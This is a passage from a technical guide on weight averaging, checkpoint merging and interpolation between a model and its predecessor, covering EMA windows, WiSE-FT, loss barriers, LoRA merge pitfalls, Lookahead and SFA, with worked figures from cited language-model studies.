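The rewritten formula also shows that the name "1−√" can refer to two different weightings, so a developer who copies the name without the formula could get nearly the reverse of the intended average. Qiao and colleagues apply the 1−√ curve to the checkpoints themselves, according to their age. With five evenly spaced checkpoints, the newest gets 52% of the weight and the oldest gets none. *QAM* applies the curve to the updates between checkpoints, to imitate a learning-rate schedule. With five checkpoints, this gives 45% of the weight to the oldest and 11% to the newest.

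### Whether to decay the learning rate as well

Ajroldi and colleagues found that the averaged weights from a long run closely tracked the performance of runs with shorter learning-rate schedules. This explains why averaging reached the AlgoPerf targets sooner, since it produced a settled model while the weights being trained were still noisy.

They then trained a speech recognition model with three learning-rate schedules: one decaying to zero, one decaying to half the peak, and one with no decay. Averaging helped substantially with little or no decay, but had almost no effect on the final model when the learning rate fell to zero. *Extra-Merge* shows the same pattern in language models, where the advantage of a uniform average shrinks as the learning rate falls.

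Averaging could not fully replace learning-rate decay, and using both gave the best results. Across the seven workloads, runs with averaging and no decay ended with worse scores than runs with decay, except on the medical images, where results varied widely between runs. The advertising and graph models reached their targets without decay, but later than with it.

*Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* is more favourable to averaging. Its experiments with image classifiers used a cosine schedule and stopped when the EMA scored best on held-out images, which was always before three quarters of the planned training. In one example, the EMA peaked at epoch 150 and then got worse as the learning rate continued to fall. The paper's explanation is that some noise during training helps these models generalise, and averaging removes that noise from the final model without removing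 it from training. The learning rate had still fallen considerably by the best stopping point, so these experiments support skipping the end of the schedule but don't show that averaging can replace the whole schedule.

A decay schedule requires the developer to choose an end date for continued training, but averaging doesn't. Qiao and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the last four checkpoints whenever they wanted to evaluate the model. They compared the averages with separate decayed runs at 25 combinations of earlier and continued training. The averages closely matched the decayed models, whereas the unaveraged checkpoints were noisier and worse.

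A developer can quickly check whether a run has enough noise to be worth averaging by mixing two neighbouring checkpoints half and half and measuring the mixture's loss. In the GPT-2 run in *Extra-Merge*, the mixture had a clearly lower loss than either checkpoint, which suggests that the weights were bouncing around a better position. If the mixture's loss falls between those of the two checkpoints, there is probably little noise for averaging to remove.

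### Averaging in recent language model runs

Language model developers use very different windows. The table gives the amount of training between the oldest and newest copy.

| Run | Copies averaged | Tokens between first and last | Learning rate during the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 6 | 8 billion | Constant |
| Qiao and colleagues, 1.22-billion-parameter model | 4 | 2.5 billion | Constant |
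| Soofi S, best-ranked merge | 13 | 300 billion | Falling to zero |
| SmolLM3-3B, in *QAM* | 5, 10 or 15 | 400, 900 or 1,400 billion | Constant |
| OpenEuroLLM-Prelude-9B, in *QAM* | 10, 20 or 40 | 360, 760 or 1,560 billion | Constant |

SK Telecom averaged six checkpoints as the last step of pretraining. It saved them 25 steps apart, or about 1.6 billion tokens, and used 1−√ weights, which favour newer checkpoints. If it used the same formula as Qiao and colleagues, the newest checkpoint had 44% of the weight. The window covered about 0.1% of pretraining, a tenth of the share that worked best on AlgoPerf. SK Telecom reports that merging consistently produced a stronger model than any single checkpoint in the window.

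That comparison concerns smoothing, because all six checkpoints come from the end of the run. The last two stages of pretraining, which taught A.X K2 to handle long documents efficiently, used about 140 billion tokens, so an average over the last 8 billion includes no checkpoint from before those stages. SK Telecom tested whether a late switch to an attention mechanism that needs less compute had damaged long-document performance. The score barely changed (from 62.80 to 62.99), but the test did not measure what averaging preserved.

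Droste and colleagues had less success with averaging. They trained Soofi S, a German and English model with about 32 billion parameters, on roughly 27 trillion tokens. They lowered its learning rate to a hundredth of the peak, held it there for 1.6 trillion tokens, and then tried lowering it to zero. The final decay brought no clear benefit, so they went back to the last checkpoint before that decay and compared it with 22 merges. The table shows two of the merges.

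| Model | German error, bits per byte | German accuracy | English error, bits per byte | English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen checkpoint | 0.3656 | 80.10% | 0.4390 | 77.39% |
| Uniform average of 13 checkpoints from the final decay | 0.3637 | 80.34% | 0.4396 | 77.28% |
| Average of the last 16 checkpoints up to the chosen one, favouring the newest | 0.3641 | 80.27% | 0.4397 | 77.37% |

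The uniform average ranked best overall, but most of its checkpoints had received extra training that the chosen checkpoint had not. The last row is a cleaner test because that merge uses no training beyond the chosen checkpoint. It gained 0.17 percentage points in German and lost 0.02 in English. With 22 merges to choose from, gains this small could easily be luck. The team kept the original checkpoint.

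A possible explanation is that averaging and decay both reduce noise. By the time Droste and colleagues tried averaging or decay, the learning rate was already so low that probably little noise was left. A.X K2's learning rate stayed constant at about a tenth of its peak during the window, which left more noise for averaging to remove.

Soofi S could have provided a useful test of retention, because German rose from about 7% of its training mixture to 15% when the learning rate began to fall. But every checkpoint in the 22 merges comes from after that change. Droste and colleagues used the benchmarks, which range from code to reading comprehension, to choose among late versions of the model. To measure retention, they would have needed to compare English scores from before and after the change, with and without averaging.

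*QAM* likewise compares its merges with other merges and with single checkpoints from the same training runs. Qiao and colleagues come closest to measuring an earlier ability. Besides words that need distant context, they tested the 1.22-billion-parameter model on words that are easier to predict from nearby text alone. Performance on these words mostly reflects general language ability. Averaging the last four checkpoints lowered perplexity on them from 2.082 to 2.041, so averaging improved long-context performance without making general prediction worse. The test doesn't show how much general ability the model lost during continued training, because it compared the average with unaveraged checkpoints from the same stage. It would also be difficult to use this test to compare the model with its predecessor, because the test documents are about 32,000 tokens long and the predecessor had trained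 on sequences of only 4,096.

### Averages that lag or break

If the averaging window is too long, the average does worse than the working weights on the new data, and its learning curve looks like a delayed copy of theirs. A shorter window on the same run should do better. Ajroldi and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem on AlgoPerf, where very long windows reduced or eliminated the time that averaging saved.

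When the aim is to retain old abilities, some lag in the average may help, and testing those abilities can show whether it does. If the average performs worse than the working weights on the new task and no better on the old one, the window is too long.

Batch normalisation, which is common in image models, causes a different failure. It rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance. During training it calculates these from the current batch, but after training it uses stored values. Averaging the weights changes the signals, so the stored values may no longer match them.

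Averaging the stored values as well does not fully solve this. Suppose a signal is the weighted sum of two independent inputs, each with variance 1. One copy of the model has weights 3 and 1, and another has 1 and 3. In both copies the signal has variance 3² + 1² = 10, so the average of the stored variances is also 10. But the averaged model has weights 2 and 2, so its signal has variance 2² + 2² = 8. Normalising with the averaged variance of 10 makes the signal about 11% too small, and similar errors can occur in many layers of a deep network.

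*Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* shows how severe the problem can be. It reports training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on a dataset with 100 categories while keeping five EMAs with different decays, along with moving averages of the normalisation statistics. The slowest EMAs failed, and such models can even diverge. Recalculating the statistics after each epoch restored the slowest EMAs to full performance, which showed that their averaged weights were sound. It also improved the faster EMAs.

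Developers can correct the averaged model's batch-normalisation statistics by passing training data through it, without changing its weights, and recording the new means and variances. If accuracy collapses as β rises, they should try this before shortening the window. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, normally don't need this correction because they don't use batch normalisation.

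In continued training, the developer also has to choose the data for this pass. Statistics from the new data alone may not suit the old task, even if the averaged weights have kept much of the old ability. A mixture of old and new examples is probably safest, but that requires having some of the old data.

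## Interpolating the finished model with its predecessor

A running average that smooths training well usually keeps almost nothing of the predecessor. With endpoint interpolation, θ(α) = (1−α)θ_old + αθ_new, the developer can choose the predecessor's share, 1−α, directly.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman et al., 2021) introduced WiSE-FT using image classifiers that could sort pictures into categories without having trained on labelled examples of them. Fine-tuning such a model on one dataset made it more accurate on similar images but less robust on different ones. Mixing in the original weights recovered accuracy on the different images and kept it high on the similar ones. Both kinds of image tested the same task, so these experiments provide less evidence about whether mixing preserves unrelated abilities. Developers have since used similar merges to restore refusals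 of harmful requests, and some repeat the merge after training on each of many tasks.

### Choosing the mixing weight

A simple sweep takes α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives nine mixtures plus the two original models. The developer tests all eleven on the new task and on the old abilities, then plots retention against adaptation to get a curve from the predecessor to the finished model. One reasonable rule is to set a minimum score for the new task and choose the model with the best retention among those that reach it. Picking the best of eleven favours models that scored well by chance, so the developer should report scores from questions that were not used in the sweep.

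Testing more values of α takes only evaluation time, whereas each additional EMA decay needs its own running average or a set of saved checkpoints. Changing the decay also changes both the predecessor's share of the average and the amount of smoothing. With interpolation, the developer can first smooth by averaging the last few checkpoints and then choose α separately.

As with running averages, the sum should use 32-bit numbers. If the new training added entries to the model's vocabulary, the predecessor has no matching weights for them, so the developer has to keep the finished model's weights for those entries unmixed.

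### Why a mixture can keep most of both

A simple model shows why the middle of the line can be a good place to stop. Suppose that the predecessor sits at the lowest point of the old task's loss (its prediction error), that the finished model sits at the lowest point of the new task's loss, and that each loss is quadratic, like a bowl. Let d = θ_new − θ_old be the whole change in the weights. The mixture lies αd away from the predecessor, so its extra loss on the old task is

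½(αd)ᵀ H_old (αd) = α² · D

Here the matrix H_old describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction, and D is the damage in the finished model. The mixture is (1−α)d short of the finished model, so it misses (1−α)² · G of the gain on the new task, where G is the finished model's whole gain. At α = 0.5, the mixture has a quarter of the damage and three quarters of the gain.

The model in the earlier example scored 80 on mathematics and 40 on law before training on law, and 76 and 88 afterward. If scores change in proportion to loss, mixtures of the two versions would score as follows.

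| α | Damage taken | Gain kept | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 36% | 79.8 | 57.3 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 96% | 77.4 | 86.1 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 99% | 76.8 | 87.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 76.0 | 88.0 |

The first steps back from the finished model give up the least gain for the damage they remove. Going from α = 1 to 0.9 removes 19% of the damage and gives up 1% of the gain, because the new loss is flat at its minimum, where the old loss still slopes.

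The midpoint is not always the best choice, though. If the developer counts each unit of old-task loss as w units of new-task loss, the combined loss is lowest at

α = G / (G + wD)

In the example, G = 48 and D = 4, so equal weighting gives α ≈ 0.92. The midpoint would be best only for a developer who valued one point of mathematics as much as twelve points of law.

The assumptions matter most at the two ends of the interpolation. If training stopped before the model reached its minimum on the new data, the loss on that data still has a slope at α = 1, so even a small step back raises that loss in proportion to the step's size. Likewise, a general-purpose predecessor is unlikely to be exactly at the minimum for any single ability, so the first step away from it may hurt that ability more than the formula predicts, or may even improve it.

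Stopping training sooner also produces a less altered model, but *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to prefer mixing. It uses WiSE-FT to mix an early and a late checkpoint from fine-tuning on worked reasoning problems. Early checkpoints gave more varied answers, late ones were right more often on a single attempt, and the mixture was meant to combine these strengths. The researchers then trained all three models further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The mixture reached higher single-attempt accuracy, with less data, than either checkpoint.

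### Loss barriers

The calculation fails if the loss rises somewhere between the two models. Song and Zheng define the height of such a loss barrier as

barrier = max over α of L(θ(α)) − max(L(θ_old), L(θ_new))

where L is the loss on whatever task is being tested. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is zero or close to it, so that a straight line through weight space joins them without passing through a region where the network works badly.

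The absence of a barrier guarantees little about retention. It ensures that no mixture has a higher loss on the old task than the worse of the two models, which is normally the finished one. A mixture with α = 0.1 could still have nearly all of the finished model's increase in loss. The favourable trade in the table also requires the loss to curve upwards along the line between the models.

A shared starting point makes a connection between the two models likely. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, leaves its output unchanged. Two networks trained separately can therefore compute the same function with their units in different orders, and averaging them mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuning mostly preserves the order that pretraining established, so corresponding weights in the two models still play similar roles. Even so, an averaged network can produce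 internal signals of the wrong size, as in the batch-normalisation example earlier. Song and Zheng cite work in which rescaling the signals removed much of an apparent barrier.

Distance also matters. If C is the sharpest curvature of the loss, then the midpoint's loss can exceed the average of the two endpoints' losses by at most

(C/8) · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

The bound grows with the square of the distance, but it describes the worst case, in which the loss curves downwards along the whole line, like the top of a hill. In a bowl with the same curvature, the midpoint does better than the average of the endpoints by exactly this amount. A large distance therefore means the merge could help or hurt more, but it does not determine whether the merge will work.

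Longer training usually moves the weights further. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, fine-tuned thousands of image classifiers on 20 tasks and merged sets of models trained on different tasks. More training steps or a higher learning rate improved the merged models up to a point, after which their performance collapsed. The study did not merge a model with its own predecessor, so the turning point may be different in that case.

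The benefit of interpolation can also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) notes that WiSE-FT with an intermediate α, such as 0.5, usually performs close to its best and beats the fine-tuned model on both familiar and unfamiliar images. This was not true of image classifiers fine-tuned with the paper's own method. The paper suggests that its method moved the weights out of the low-loss region that ordinary fine-tuned models share with the pretrained model.

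### Merges of Qwen2.5 models

The strongest evidence against relying on interpolation comes from Harmon and colleagues, who tried it on public language models and concluded that it does not reliably reduce forgetting. In two of their cases, they mixed OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker3-7B separately with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned model both started from. Both had been trained on worked reasoning. Harmon and colleagues report the old model's share of the mix, so their 0.8 is α = 0.2 here.

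The table shows results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Each number is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, corrected for lucky guesses.

| Finished model and subject | Predecessor (α = 0) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 | Finished model (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker, mathematics | 65.3 | 70.1 | 63.1 | 72.1 |
| OpenThinker, science and technology | 67.4 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
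| OpenThinker3, mathematics | 65.3 | 27.0 | 12.6 | 81.1 |
| OpenThinker3, science and technology | 67.4 | 30.9 | 30.4 | 70.6 |

There was a large barrier between OpenThinker3 and its predecessor. Both original models answered about two thirds of the questions or more correctly, but no mixture of them answered even a third correctly. The mixtures often repeated words, phrases or numbers without giving a final answer. Merging was far worse than not merging, since OpenThinker3 had forgotten only 8.4% of questions across all the benchmarks before the merge.

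Harmon and colleagues summarize the OpenThinker merge at α = 0.2 as a marginal overall improvement, but it worked better than that suggests. It kept about 71% of the finished model's gain in mathematics and scored slightly above the predecessor in science and technology, where the finished model had lost 7 points.

The improvement also appears on individual questions. In the liberal arts subjects, OpenThinker on its own forgot 15.8% of the questions, compared with 9.4% for the mixture with α = 0.8 and 3.7% for the one with α = 0.2. Some of the 3.7% may be chance, because the models' answers are partly random and can change between attempts. In the main text, Harmon and colleagues compare the mixtures with the finished model, which shows how much of the new training a merge undoes. Retention has to be judged against the predecessor, and in this case merging clearly helped.

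These results warrant caution because the table covers only multiple-choice mathematics, while OpenThinker had improved most on problems that require a written answer. The scores also don't follow the quadratic formula, which predicts that a mixture keeps 36% of the gain at α = 0.2 and 96% at α = 0.8. In mathematics, the mixture with α = 0.8 scored below both original models. A developer who trusted the formula and tested only large values of α would have concluded that merging failed.

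Harmon and colleagues suggest two explanations for their failures. One is that they merged only two models at a time, whereas earlier studies often merged eight or more. This can't explain the difference between the two cases above, because the OpenThinker merge and WiSE-FT also use two models.

The other explanation is distance. Harmon and colleagues divided the length of the change in the weights, ‖θ_new − θ_old‖, by the length of the old weights, ‖θ_old‖:

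| Model | Size of the change | Study's verdict on merging |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 0.6% | Mergeable |
| OpenThinker-7B | 1.8% | Mergeable |
| OpenThinker3-7B | just over 20% | Failed severely |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 87% | Failed |

This fits the two OpenThinker models well. OpenThinker3 moved about eleven times as far from their shared predecessor as the other model did, which makes the bound on the midpoint's loss more than 120 times as large. With only two such models, though, it is hard to separate the effect of distance from that of other differences in their training. The study also describes OpenThinker3's training inconsistently, as supervised fine-tuning in one place and reinforcement learning in another.

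Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5-7B further on code, fits the pattern less well. Its weights moved furthest, yet merging harmed it much less than it harmed OpenThinker3. The model listed in the study as the predecessor scored 58.0 overall. Mixtures containing 20% and 80% of the older model scored 56.0 and 53.9. Spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, scored lower, at 49.9 and 46.1.

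The result may be mild because the experiment merged Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with its own instruction-tuned version instead of with its predecessor, Qwen2.5-7B. In seven of eight subject groups, the scores listed for Qwen2.5-7B are identical to those that Harmon and colleagues report elsewhere for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The scores listed for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B likewise match those of its instruction-tuned version in seven of eight groups. If the experiment did merge those two models, the 87% applies to that pair. Until someone confirms which models were merged, the Coder result is weak evidence about merging a model with a distant predecessor.

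The published scores also cover only two mixing weights, both of which give the old model at least 20%, so they don't show whether a smaller share would have helped.

### The repair of SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a successful repair that used a smaller share. SmolLM3 is an open language model with 3 billion parameters, released in July 2025. After the main pretraining, Hugging Face used 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. It then trained the model on roughly 140 billion tokens of reasoning examples, tuned it to follow instructions, and trained it to prefer better answers.

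The later stages improved mathematics, coding and several other skills, but the model got worse on RULER, a test of long inputs. Hugging Face traced the decline to the reasoning stage. The preference training may also have contributed, since its examples were at most 24,000 tokens long.

To make the repair, Hugging Face first averaged checkpoints from the preference training. It then mixed 90% of that average with 10% of a checkpoint from the middle of training that handled long inputs well (α = 0.9). This ratio performed best and brought the RULER score back to the base model's level on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

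This recovery is much larger than the quadratic formula predicts, since a mixture at α = 0.9 should still have 81% of the damage. This is possibly because a small change in loss can cause a large change in a benchmark score, for example when a model that almost finds the right passage in a long document starts to find it. The first averaging step may also have contributed, but Hugging Face doesn't report separate scores for the two steps, so their effects can't be separated.

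The evidence on adaptation is weaker. Hugging Face reports that the merged model maintained its performance across a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't give scores from before and after the merge. It also doesn't identify the earlier checkpoint, which may have come from a side branch of training rather than from the released model's direct history.

Still, the case shows that heavy training on reasoning does not always rule out a useful merge. It also suggests including values of α close to 1 in the sweep, such as 0.9 and 0.95, particularly when the model has lost one ability and the developer wants to keep nearly everything else. When a model has moved far from its predecessor, it is worth reading some of the mixtures' answers before running a full set of tests, because endless repetition of the kind Harmon and colleagues saw is easy to spot.

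### Merging adapters

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves memory by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W_old, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses

W_new = W_old + BA

The correct mixture with the predecessor is W_old + αBA. A script that treats B and A as ordinary weights and multiplies both by α produces W_old + α²BA. At α = 0.5, this adds a quarter of the update BA instead of half. Multiplying only one of the two matrices by α fixes the error.

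Averaging the adapter's starting and final values causes a different error. LoRA normally starts with B at zero and A at random values, A_start, so that the addition is zero at first. Mixing each matrix with its own starting value gives

αB · ((1−α)A_start + αA) = α²BA + α(1−α)BA_start

The first term is too small, and the second contains random numbers that were never meant to affect the finished model.

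The same trap exists when the predecessor already has an adapter, B₀A₀, and continued training changes it to B₁A₁. Mixing the factors separately gives

correct mixture − α(1−α)(B₁ − B₀)(A₁ − A₀)

Averaging the factors separately can cancel the adapter completely. If B₀ and A₀ are both 1, and B₁ and A₁ are both −1, the two adapters are equivalent because each product is 1, but the averaged factors are both 0, and so is their product. A sign flip like this is unlikely when one adapter was trained from the other. In that case, the error scales with the change in B times the change in A. It is small after a brief run, so a quick test can easily miss it, but it grows as the factors move.

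A safe method is to add each adapter to its full weight matrix before interpolating. To keep the result in adapter form, the developer can place the two adapters side by side:

B = [(1−α)B₀, αB₁], with A₀ stacked on top of A₁

Multiplying these gives exactly (1−α)B₀A₀ + αB₁A₁, but the adapter is twice as large. With running averages too, an EMA of B multiplied by an EMA of A is generally not the EMA of BA.

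## Averaging during training and continuing from the average

Endpoint interpolation mixes in the predecessor's weights once, after training. Feedback averaging mixes a reference copy into the working weights during training, and whether this protects old abilities depends largely on which copy the developer uses. Averaging with a reference that moves along with training acts much like a lower learning rate, whereas merging with a fixed copy of the predecessor pulls the model back towards its old weights each time, however long training lasts.

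### Lookahead and SFA

Zhang, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *Lookahead Optimizer*, proposed a moving reference as a way to make training faster and more stable. An ordinary optimiser updates the working weights, which they call fast weights. After every k steps, a second set of "slow" weights moves a fraction α of the way towards the fast weights, and the fast weights restart from there:

```
slow ← θ_old
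repeat until training ends:
    θ ← slow
    take k optimiser steps on θ
    slow ← (1−α)·slow + α·θ
release slow
```

Zhang and colleagues mostly used k = 5 or 10 and α = 0.5 or 0.8. The method helps most where the loss has high curvature and the fast weights oscillate, because the interpolation lands between the extremes. When they tested an image classifier after every update, its accuracy tended to fall during the fast steps and recover at each merge. Their experiments covered image classification, language modelling and translation, but not forgetting.

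Sequential fine-tuning with averaging (SFA), from Kleiman and colleagues, uses a reference a that doesn't move during the task:

```
a ← θ_old
θ ← θ_old
for t = 1 to T:
    take one optimiser step on θ
    if t is a multiple of k, or t = T:
        θ ← β·a + (1−β)·θ
release θ
```

β is the share given to the reference. The developer sets the interval k as a fraction of the run, and the last merge always comes at the end. If the interval is the whole run, SFA merges only once and is equivalent to endpoint interpolation with α = 1−β.

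In Lookahead, α is the share given to the new weights in the average, and *Generalization and Optimization of SGD with Lookahead* (2025) calls it the outer step size. Kleiman and colleagues instead report the share given to the old slow weights, so their Lookahead strength of 0.75 means α = 0.25.

### When averaging is only a lower learning rate

The simplest form of feedback replaces the working weights with their EMA after every step. Let m(t) be the average and u(t) the change that the optimiser makes at step t, which is −η · g(t) for plain gradient descent. Each step now starts from m(t−1), so

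m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1−β) · [m(t−1) + u(t)] = m(t−1) + (1−β) · u(t)

The averaging only multiplies each step by 1−β, so the model follows the same path as it would with a lower learning rate. The update rule has no term for the predecessor. With β = 0.999, the model trains at a thousandth of the intended learning rate and would learn so little that it would probably forget very little.

The result also holds for Adam, a common optimiser that scales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients, provided the developer does not change those running averages. The result is consistent with the weighted sum for an ordinary EMA, which gives the predecessor a share of β^T. That sum is still correct when the average feeds back into training, but the share then means little because each new set of working weights already contains the previous average.

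Lookahead with k = 1, which merges after every update, is the same procedure. Kleiman and colleagues ran it with α = 0.5, which is in effect fine-tuning at half the learning rate.

With a larger k, the two are no longer identical, because the optimiser takes several full-size steps and computes gradients along the way. They can still be close. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simplified model with a bowl-shaped loss, where an ordinary step removes a fraction ηλ of the remaining distance to the minimum. With r = (1−ηλ)^k, their formula for the share of the noise variance that Lookahead leaves simplifies to

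α(1+r) / [α(1+r) + 2(1−α)]

Take k = 5, α = 0.5 and ηλ = 0.1. The table gives calculated values.

| Method | Distance covered in five steps | Noise variance, relative to full learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full learning rate | 41% | 100% |
| Half learning rate | 23% | 49% |
| Lookahead | 20% | 44% |

In flatter directions, the last two rows become nearly equal. The differences matter more in sharply curved directions. Zhang and colleagues found settings in this model where Lookahead settled to a given noise level faster than the plain optimiser. For retention, the obvious control is ordinary fine-tuning with a lower learning rate. On both subjects in Kleiman and colleagues' Math-to-Law tests, Lookahead with four merges and α = 0.5 scored within half a percentage point of fine-tuning at half the learning rate.

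Patsenker and colleagues propose a partial form of feedback called BELAY. At each step, the working weights move part of the way towards a separately stored EMA, and the EMA moves part of the way towards them. The two sets stay separate, but they are tied to each other and not to the predecessor. If the optimiser pushes steadily in one direction, and the two pulls are equal and much weaker than that push, both sets eventually move at about half the usual speed. In the spring picture described earlier, giving the reference infinite mass would fix it in place and produce SFA with a merge at every step. Patsenker and colleagues tested BELAY's speed and stability on small problems, such as generating handwritten digits, but did not test retention.

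### A fixed reference as a penalty on distance

A merge towards a fixed reference has a simple interpretation. Let z be the working weights just before the merge. Kleiman and colleagues show that the merged weights are the single value of x that minimises

½‖x − z‖² + [β / (2(1−β))] · ‖x − a‖²

The left-hand term penalises undoing the new training, and the other penalises distance from the reference. Setting the derivative to zero gives

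(x − z) + [β/(1−β)] · (x − a) = 0

and multiplying by 1−β gives x = βa + (1−β)z, which is the SFA merge. With β = 0.5, the two distances count equally. With β = 0.159, distance from the reference counts about 19% as much as distance from z.

For plain gradient descent, a merge after every step is exactly the same as training with a permanent penalty. Adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ_old‖² to the loss, where λ is now the penalty's strength, changes each update to

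θ ← (1−ηλ)θ + ηλθ_old − ηg

SFA gives the same update if β = ηλ and the optimiser's learning rate is η/(1−ηλ). The higher learning rate compensates for the merge, which also shrinks the step just taken.

The match does not hold with Adam. Adam rescales the whole gradient, including the part from the penalty, so the pull towards θ_old differs from one weight to another. An SFA merge moves every weight the same fraction of the way back to θ_old. This is closer to the weight decay in AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights directly, except that SFA pulls them towards θ_old instead of zero.

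The main weakness of this penalty is that it treats all weights alike. A small change to one weight may ruin an old ability, while a large change to another may be harmless. Kleiman and colleagues show that a separate gradient step on the penalty in elastic weight consolidation is also an interpolation, but one that gives the reference a larger share for weights that matter more to the old task. SFA doesn't use the old data needed to estimate those shares, so it treats harmless and harmful changes the same way.

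### How far the model can move

The strength of SFA depends on both β and the number of merges K. If no training happened between merges, K of them would multiply the distance from the reference by (1−β)^K. Kleiman and colleagues choose a total strength, β_end, and find the share for each merge from

β = 1 − (1−β_end)^(1/K)

For β_end = 0.5 and K = 4, this gives β ≈ 0.159. Four such merges in a row would halve the distance.

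In practice, the model trains between merges, so their total effect is weaker. Suppose training consists of four equal stretches, each moving the weights a distance d in the same direction. Without averaging, the model ends 4d from the predecessor. The table shows its distance from the predecessor at the end of each stretch, after any merge, in units of d.

| Method | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 | Stretch 4 | Share of full distance |
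|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| SFA, β_end = 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.55 | 2.14 | 2.64 | 66% |
| Lookahead, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 50% |
| Endpoint interpolation, α = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 50% |

SFA leaves more than half of the distance because each merge shrinks only the movement that came before it. All four merges shrink the first stretch, but only the last one shrinks the fourth. Lookahead halves every stretch once. At these settings, Lookahead, which has a moving reference, therefore stays closer to the predecessor than SFA, which has a fixed one.

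The order reverses in a longer run. If training continues for 40 such stretches with the same strength at each merge, the model ends 40d away without averaging and 20d away with Lookahead, whose reference moves. SFA's reference is fixed, so the distance levels off at about 5.3d, where each merge removes as much as the next stretch adds.

We can check this picture against distances that Kleiman and colleagues measured. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on mathematics and then on law, using SFA with β = 0.5 at every merge. If training moves in equal steps along a straight line, the predicted share of the full distance is (1 − 0.5^K)/K.

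| Merges during law training | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 12.0% |

The row with one merge had to match the prediction, because the merge halves the distance by simple arithmetic. The other rows do test the prediction, and it is surprisingly accurate for such a crude model. The measured distances are slightly larger than predicted, which could happen if the path bends or if the optimiser moves faster after a merge.

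In real training, each merge affects the updates that follow. Pulling the model back usually leaves it with more of the new task to relearn, so the next gradients may be larger or point in a different direction. In one run, Kleiman and colleagues measured the loss just before and after each merge. Later merges often reduced the loss on both old and new tasks, but an early merge could briefly raise some losses. The percentages above are therefore only guides for choosing a first setting, and equal distances from the predecessor don't guarantee equal retention.

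Frequent merges may also help because each one joins two models that are closer together. In the example with β = 0.5 and four merges, the working weights are never more than 1.9d from the reference at a merge, compared with 4d for endpoint interpolation. The worst-case bound on a loss barrier grows with the square of this distance, so it is about a fifth as large with the frequent merges. This may help explain why SFA kept far more mathematics on Llama 2-7B than endpoint interpolation with α = 0.25, even though both should leave the model about equally far from its predecessor.

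### Restarting from an EMA

Studies have reported conflicting results on whether restarting from a running average helps. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, one experiment trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and replaced the working weights with their EMA after every pass through the data. Final accuracy fell from 75.83% to 74.47%. The paper's tentative explanation is that the EMA is a less noisy point near the current weights but isn't in a better region, so the benefit disappears once noisy training resumes.

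The settings suggest another possible cause, which is that restarting from the EMA may have acted like a drastic cut in the learning rate. The experiment updated the EMA every 16 steps with a decay of 0.992, or about 20 updates per pass. Each restart makes the EMA and the working weights identical, so the EMA has only those 20 updates to follow the next pass. If the weights moved steadily in a straight line, the EMA would cover about 8% of the distance, and the next restart would discard the other 92%. An EMA with a decay of 0.99, updated at every step, would cover about 70%.

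*Switch EMA* also restarts from the average after each pass, and reports faster convergence and better final results on tasks ranging from image classification to language modelling. Its theory is weaker than its experiments. The paper proves that its method leaves less noise than ordinary training or an ordinary EMA, but the variance it derives simplifies to that of ordinary training with the learning rate multiplied by the new weights' share in the average. That is the variance of restarting from the average at every step, whereas the method restarts once per pass. A developer could also get the same reduction by lowering the learning rate.

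This doesn't show whether a fixed reference helps retention. The network in the ResNet-18 experiment had no earlier ability to preserve, and the experiment measured accuracy only on the task being trained. Its restarts also mixed in only recent weights from the same run. SFA mixes in a model that already performs the old task well, so a small loss on the new task can be worth accepting, but only a test of both tasks can show whether it is.

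### How often to merge

Changing the number of merges without adjusting β also changes the total strength, as the Pythia distances show. With the conversion formula, the number of merges and the total strength can be chosen largely independently. The table gives values for β_end = 0.5 on the straight path used above.

| Merges | β at each merge | Share of full distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
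| 4 | 0.159 | 66% |
| 148 | 0.0047 | 72% |
| 740 | 0.0009 | 72% |

The last three rows match schedules that Kleiman and colleagues tested on the language model Qwen3-1.7B, merging every 185 updates, every 5 updates and every update. More frequent merging moved SFA slightly towards law and away from mathematics, as expected from the distances. Lookahead shifted the same way, which would not be expected from the example, because its α was the same at every frequency and should leave half the distance in each case.

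Four merges are a reasonable starting point when the new task is quick to learn. For tasks that take longer to learn, early merges can pull the model back before it has learned much. In image experiments by Kleiman and colleagues, the best schedules merged only near the end of each task.

Rounding can add an unplanned merge. If a run has 45 updates and the merge interval is a quarter of the run, k rounds down to 11, so SFA merges after updates 11, 22, 33 and 44, and again after update 45. The developer should use the actual number of merges to calculate β.

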